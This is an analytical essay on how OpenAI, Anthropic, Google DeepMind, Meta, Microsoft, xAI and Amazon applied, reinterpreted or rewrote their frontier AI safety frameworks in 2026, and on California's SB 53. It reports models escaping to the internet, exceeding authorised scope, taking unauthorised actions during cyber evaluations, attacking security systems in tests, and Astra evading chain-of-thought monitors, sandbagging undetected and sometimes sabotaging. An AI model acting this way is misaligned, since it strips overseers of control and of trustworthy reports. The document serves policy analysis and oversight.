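In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections that its framework required at that level against misaligned behaviour, meaning the model acting against its developers' or users' intentions. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also violated SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

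OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that a High cyber model needs these protections only if it can also act on its own over long periods, and that tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The framework's wording fits the critics' reading better. OpenAI lists protection against misalignment as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model, without any condition. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in a neighbouring column, which describes the danger. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the protections exist to reduce that danger. Elsewhere, a developer can even argue under the framework that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously. But the suggested evidence is a set of evaluations showing this inability, and OpenAI relied on indirect measures because it had no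 definitive test of long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It was cautious about cybersecurity, treating the model as High because it could not rule that level out, but not about autonomy, where it accepted incomplete evidence that the model lacked the capability. When a company writes an ambiguous rule, interprets it and benefits from the looser reading, its interpretation can have the same effect as a waiver without requiring formal sign-off.

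### Astra reaches the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

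| The April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls; other Astra work continued |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated its research systems more strictly, and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
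| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Published no update |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile. OpenAI had been slowing down since the Hugging Face incident. The company says that for two weeks it paused the training of its latest models for release, and that it put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. But in an 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and that some Astra training and evaluation already met them. So some development continued while the company was still building the protections.

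On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it specified the necessary controls in August and continued only the work that satisfied them, and that until 1 September it had determined only that Astra might be Critical. The framework does not require the company to publish the standard, or to wait until every other project complies. However, its detailed list of security practices covers only High models, and OpenAI has not published an equivalent list for Critical ones. The public therefore has OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and many of the test results, but no standard to compare them with.

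The last row records a missed expectation rather than a broken promise, since OpenAI had written only that it expected to update the framework. The delay still matters because an update in early 2026 would have set the Critical standard before anyone had a finished Critical model to sell. By August, the people choosing the standard knew which product's release depended on it.

*Path to Astra* reports the company's belief that the safeguards were sufficient. It does not mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. Both may have agreed with it.

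### How strong the safeguards were

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to try to obtain forbidden cyber assistance, a large improvement on the 59% refused by OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover the models' own refusals. OpenAI also added automated filters and limited who could use the strongest functions.

The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model that can recognise a test might behave differently outside one.

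Other results were worse. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these conditions were artificial and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But monitoring, one of the main protections that justified the release, had become less reliable on a more dangerous model.

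OpenAI later found a serious weakness in a different set of safeguards, which were meant to keep attackers from extracting the hidden reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model. An attacker could use this reasoning to train another model with similar skills and fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time. Updated safeguards on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reduced this to 0.2%. OpenAI used strong attacks of its own in these tests, so outsiders may have done less well.

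The release was also more restricted than usual. Approved organisations received Astra first, and other customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would hinder some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. These limits work as compensating controls and cost the company some sales.

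It is not clear that competition determined the release date. OpenAI began the release 27 days after its first announcement about Astra's capabilities, which is fast for a company that was still writing new security rules. But OpenAI gave no commercial reason for the timing, and nobody has produced internal messages like those from Boeing or Countrywide.

### The release that OpenAI held back

Within weeks OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

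Training stopped again after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These decisions had major drawbacks for OpenAI. The company estimated that its new monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. Delays also gave competitors time to catch up, and the company later described the September halt as a competitive sacrifice, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The decisions are good evidence that an AI company's leaders will sometimes put a safety concern ahead of a launch.

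The shelved release is weaker evidence about the framework. OpenAI attributed the decision to its safety standards in general and did not identify a threshold or rule that had blocked the release. The advisory group may have recommended the decision, or leaders may have reached it alone. A chief executive can use the same discretion to overrule cautious advisers or to stop a model they would have approved.

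The commercial incentives had changed as well. After the Hugging Face attack, another escape could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so caution also had a commercial benefit. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, and delaying an upgrade is easier than delaying a response to a competitor's new model. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI urgently needed, with no recent accident to make the danger obvious.

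### Outside assessors and a call for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety work from inside the company (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

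In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised such assessors "employee-like access". Several researchers complained that the company had delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

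The restriction on conversations matters because reporters learned about the hurried GPT-4o tests from people inside the company. An outsider who sees only model results and official documents might never learn that staff had objected. The assessors can publish findings, but OpenAI has not given them a vote on releases.

California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of having a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. If the case produces internal records, they may show what the Safety Advisory Group recommended about Astra and how leaders responded.

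On 30 November Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and a group of researchers called for limits on every leading developer. According to Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026), they proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold, under common rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. On the same day OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had weakened its own pause pledge earlier in the year, announced that it was delaying the training of its next advanced model.

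The proposal fits Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone gets only part of the safety benefit because its rivals slow down less. Common limits would stop a less careful rival from setting the standard, whereas the April 2025 clause, which OpenAI has not withdrawn, lets the company lower its safeguards in response to such a rival.

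## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the rule itself was rewritten

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. From September 2023, the policy's central promise was to pause if safeguards lagged behind capabilities. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that requirement and replaced it with a promise that depends partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax a requirement that otherwise stays in force.

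### Who can change the policy and who interprets it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company, but it can't veto an amendment.

The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead, and normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The same officer helps draft the policy, makes the judgement calls on what it means and approves decisions under it, much as NASA's booster manager both imposed a launch constraint and waived it. The board must approve amendments to the policy, but not ordinary findings that a model complies with it.

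Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

The policy has no procedure for granting an exception. Under the closest provision, Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards it has described in a published report or disclose "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in its next report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so the public may learn of a departure six months late.

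### The amendments and their timing

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy. The latest version appears to be the ninth, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Six of the eight amendments eased or deferred a requirement.

| Date | Version | What Anthropic eased or deferred | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
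| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Commitment to define the next level's tests in advance | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Protection against theft by some insiders | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | The promise to pause | The same month as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Part of the threshold for novel weapons | Shortly before Mythos came out in June |
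| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | The threshold for automated AI research; staff access to unredacted reports | The month after that release |

The dates alone are weak evidence, because Anthropic releases a major model every couple of months and almost any date falls within a few weeks of a release. The content of the changes and the reasons for them are better evidence.

When it released version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four instances in which it had not met the letter of the original policy. It had completed one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified test tasks. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to show that a model would stay below the danger threshold after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

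The breaches were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy. It doubled the testing interval, reworded the passage on test tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it relied on keeping better track of its own practice. Anthropic argued that testing every three months had led to rushed work, which is plausible. But lengthening the interval would have ended the breach even if three months had been the right interval.

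The May 2025 amendment is harder to judge. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. ASL-3 already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment, version 2.2, widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

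The company gave reasons based on risk. It thought the main danger from weapons knowledge was that many people would use an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model past its safeguards) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated research, it was more worried about a model committing sabotage inside the company. None of these reasons involves competition. But Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it first had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether its security staff had found the old standard unnecessary or out of reach. An exception for Opus 4 with an end date would have kept the old standard as the target.

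### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Provision | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Company plans, plus industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
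| When Anthropic must delay | When its safeguards are inadequate | Only for a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors are demonstrably safe |
| What ends the delay | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards or, where Anthropic was ahead, loss of its significant lead |
| Safeguards for future models | Standards attached to safety levels | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
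| Automated AI research | One threshold at full automation of entry-level research, another at dramatic acceleration | One threshold, at two years' progress in a single year |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed an exception to the old promise. The company could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic removed the promise in 2026, before this exception applied. It cited no such case, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on, had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

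Under the new version, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument and it cannot yet match their protection. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

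Neither duty to delay covers a close race against one careless rival, which is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. The duty to match safe competitors also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each has an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all of them are is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six. When Anthropic is ahead, a rival can end the delay by catching up, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

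The new documents compensate for some of this. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models, how well its safeguards work, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it relies partly on the argument that other developers' systems make the danger unavoidable, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is the strongest control in version 3.0, because it records that competitors affected the decision and the chief executive no longer has the final say.

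The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI valued the reports and the Roadmap for their transparency but pointed out that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic will "openly grade" but explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. This was a demanding target, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it did so on 6 October, almost three months early. Other goals were easier to meet. In April Anthropic marked one as achieved because it had launched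 some ambitious security research projects, though the goal did not require the projects to succeed.

### Thresholds that moved again

The threshold for automated research determines which models count as highly capable, so raising it postpones any duty to delay. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two old thresholds, the ability to do all entry-level research work, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, omitted that threshold.

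Rewriting the rule removed the obligation triggered by the model's research ability, but it did not save Anthropic much immediate work. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic had already promised such reports for its most capable new models, and had published one for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 also recommends a similar argument for models in a position to commit sabotage.

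The definition changed again in April and July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. This second condition is demanding. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined increase is ninefold, and fitting two years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold increase.

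In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This fits the stated purpose, but AI could still be doing a large share of Anthropic's research in that case, and the danger of handing it that work doesn't depend on whether something else, such as a chip shortage, is slowing the field down.

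The May 2026 change to the weapons threshold raised the bar for capability but lowered it for harm. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model had to be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but the harm only had to be comparable to COVID-19.

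Some amendments added protection. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also reduced the guaranteed readers of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### Rewriting instead of granting an exception

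An amendment has advantages over a waiver. Anthropic's board has to approve it, the new text is public, and anyone can dispute the reasons for it. Nobody outside NASA could have followed the shuttle's O-ring waivers in the same way. Also, if a requirement is wrong for every model, granting repeated exceptions would hide the fact that the rule is bad.

An amendment covers every later model and nobody has to renew it, whereas an exception covers one case and whoever grants it has to explain why that case is different. An amendment also changes the standard reviewers use to judge compliance. An outside firm checking Anthropic's procedures in 2027 would presumably ask whether the company had followed version 3.4, and could find nothing wrong with a release that the 2025 policy would have stopped.

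The changes also take some effort to follow. Anthropic's history page links to marked-up copies for several small amendments but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The changelog entry for version 3.0, the largest change so far, consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement. For a complete rewrite, a table of withdrawn commitments would be easier to read than a marked-up copy.

### The argument against pausing alone

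Anthropic argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If the most careful company stops, the others continue, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped loses access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over regulation and industry practice. The public may then be in more danger than before.

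Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can encourage others to improve their safety practices. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the practices. He acknowledges that a company in second place can also do this to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

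Another argument is that a company misleads everyone who relies on its promise if it expects to break that promise under pressure. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

The main argument depends on Anthropic being right that its rivals are considerably more dangerous, which every developer has a motive to believe about the others. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company keeps its lead without pausing, 2% if it pauses and still keeps its lead, and 15% if a careless rival takes over. Pausing then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 23%. If the rival is nearly as careful, with a risk of 6%, pausing lowers the overall risk up to a 75% chance of losing the lead.

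### The critics' reply

Competition was the foreseeable reason a company might want to break a promise to pause. A pledge that can be dropped under competitive pressure constrains the company mainly when the company would lose little by pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

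Conditional promises can also leave every developer waiting for the others. If three developers each agree to delay only when the others are demonstrably safe, all three can keep their promises without delaying. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. But a company that makes a pledge alone may not persuade others to follow, and if it loses its competitive position as a result, its example may discourage them.

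Critics also dispute that the benefits of leading outweigh the harms. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate.

Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. If rivals sped up when Anthropic delayed a model, or quickly took its customers and released systems with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's argument would gain support. If they slowed down as well, a lone pause would look more useful than the company claims. The critics would have a strong case if Anthropic weakened a threshold each time a model approached it, or repeatedly used rivals' conduct to justify releases in its Risk Reports. The most informative test would be a commercially damaging delay while Anthropic was behind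 its rivals and no recent accident had made caution popular.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

The summer did not provide that test. Claude models took unauthorised actions, some against outside organisations, during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and such evaluations reward persistence in getting round obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error. The evaluations resumed under new rules for outside testers.

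Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reported. Product teams stopped developing new features, and reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These measures were expensive, but they followed embarrassing incidents and came when OpenAI was slowing down for similar reasons, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do alone. The company was using its general freedom to be cautious, since the policy's clauses on competitors did not call for these measures. Version 3.1 had spelled out that freedom by stating that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

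On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else followed.

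Anthropic had largely carried out that commitment within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that also assesses OpenAI, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

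Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic staff may now share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is more restrictive.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, belongs to the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a government appoints bank examiners.

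The delay announced on 30 November is a better test of the company's willingness to stop. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's description of the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. By Amodei's account, leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

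Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety work is exempt from the wait.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replied that no outsider had seen the original start date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. In an October filing for its stock-market listing, the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. It continued to release products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches still accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. METR's staff may be able to check the dates, but no one else would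 know them unless the staff published them.

The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down unless forced to, but it doesn't show that the company would slow down if it were behind its competitors. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

By early December, Anthropic had not added the higher standard for pretraining or the 14-day wait to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could drop either without an amendment. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. Anthropic's October Roadmap set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

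## Other AI developers' frameworks and the law on departing from them

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, they include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so whether a release is legal can now depend on a loosely worded clause.

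### Five frameworks compared

The versions listed here appear to be current. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as an OpenAI document, appeared in February, and xAI (2026) issued the latest version of its framework in June. Amazon wrote its framework for the Paris AI summit in early 2025, and its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that it still relied on the framework that October.

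| Developer and version | Who approves a release | Can a risk body block it? | Exceptions | Can rivals' conduct lower requirements? | Disclosure of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function", not identified | That function can refuse, but its members and independence are unknown | Some "low-risk" releases may skip the capability assessment | Yes; where similar models "have few mitigations", the added risk "is likely low" | An "aim" to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
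| Meta, 2, 7 April 2026 | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No separate veto | None | No express clause, but Meta may revisit safeguards as "industry practices evolve" | Internal reports; public reasons for changes to the framework |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | No separate veto | None | Yes; the risk rating may take account of "currently available open-weights models" | Internal reports; material changes public within 30 days |
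| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Nobody named | No separate veto | None | No clause | Incident reports where the law requires them |
| Amazon, undated (early 2025) | "Senior leadership" | No separate veto | None | Possibly; a dangerous model must add to "existing tools" | No provision |

None of the five developers has a general procedure for granting exceptions. Google DeepMind comes closest. A footnote in its framework lets it skip the usual assessment for releases to small groups, such as trusted testers, if the governance function would accept the risk even from a model that had crossed a danger threshold. This exemption is sensible because the approver has to assume the worst about a model nobody has fully tested. In any other hard case, a company that wants to depart from its framework has to reinterpret, amend or break it.

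The people who assess risk also have little independence from the people who want to release the model. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. One passage of Meta's framework lets either of them approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, but the reports, including any about releases these two officials wrongly approved, will go to both of them as well as to an internal governance team. At Amazon, the testing team reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and a lawyer.

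The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement overall, but called its new governance section thin and found little accountability to outsiders.

In April 2026, Meta weakened the actions its framework requires at the high and critical risk levels but made those levels easier to reach. Meta had promised in an earlier version to "stop development" of a model that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate. The rewrite changed the action at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A model now generally needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe to reach these levels, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore need safeguards, but no level automatically stops work. Meta also limits its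 protection of the most dangerous models' weights to what is "commercially practicable", which lets it consider the harm of falling behind competitors.

Meta does give figures as an example of what it would accept. A model should respond safely to at least 80% of requests in a test on biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards. The second figure is low, since up to 60% of those attempts could succeed, but an outsider with access to the test could check whether Meta had met it. xAI (2025) described its previous framework as containing quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version mentions "risk tiers" and safety margins but gives no numbers for them, so it would be much harder to prove that xAI had departed from it.

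### How a rival's safeguards enter the assessment

Google DeepMind judges whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack by comparing it with a world without generative AI, so competitors' releases cannot change that baseline. But when deciding how much protection such a model needs, the company, like OpenAI, considers what is already on the market. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause, while Google DeepMind does not promise to disclose that a rival's weak safeguards influenced its decision.

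Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging release safeguards on a model that could automate AI research. This distinction makes sense because a second laboratory losing control of its own research would be a new danger, whereas a terrorist who can already use a rival's unguarded model gains little from another one. The company can still match its security to that of similar models. It argues that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them.

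Microsoft's approach gives rivals more influence because the company can consider open-weight models, which anyone can download, when it rates the danger itself. Suppose a Microsoft model would significantly help someone with a scientific education but no special expertise to make a known biological weapon. Microsoft would rate this danger as high. If a competitor then released an open-weight model that gave the same help, Microsoft's model would add little, and the company could lower its rating to medium. It could then release the model with ordinary safeguards and without the further review that a high rating triggers. However, Microsoft also makes the clearest promise of the five to stop, committing to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

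### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, or Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million:

1. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it ensures that staff follow the rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
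2. It must comply with that framework.
3. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
4. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework.
5. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule", according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).
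6. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law creates no new liability for the harm an AI system causes.

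SB 53 forbids an exception only if the developer's own framework does not allow it. Disclosing an unauthorised exception does not make it legal. But if the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, or lets the developer take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, the developer can use that freedom without breaking the law. A developer can also amend its framework before doing what the old version prohibited. Anthropic's amendment of May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, would have been lawful under SB 53 with a published justification. Developers have 30 days to publish an amendment, so one could release a model before the public saw the change. The state cannot reject a justification under the act for being weak, and wanting to keep up with a rival could be enough.

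The public should learn of an exception from the report at release, if the developer describes its compliance candidly. However, under the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment, so it triggers no public report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but departing from the framework is not in itself such an incident. The term covers events such as deaths caused by a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public-records law.

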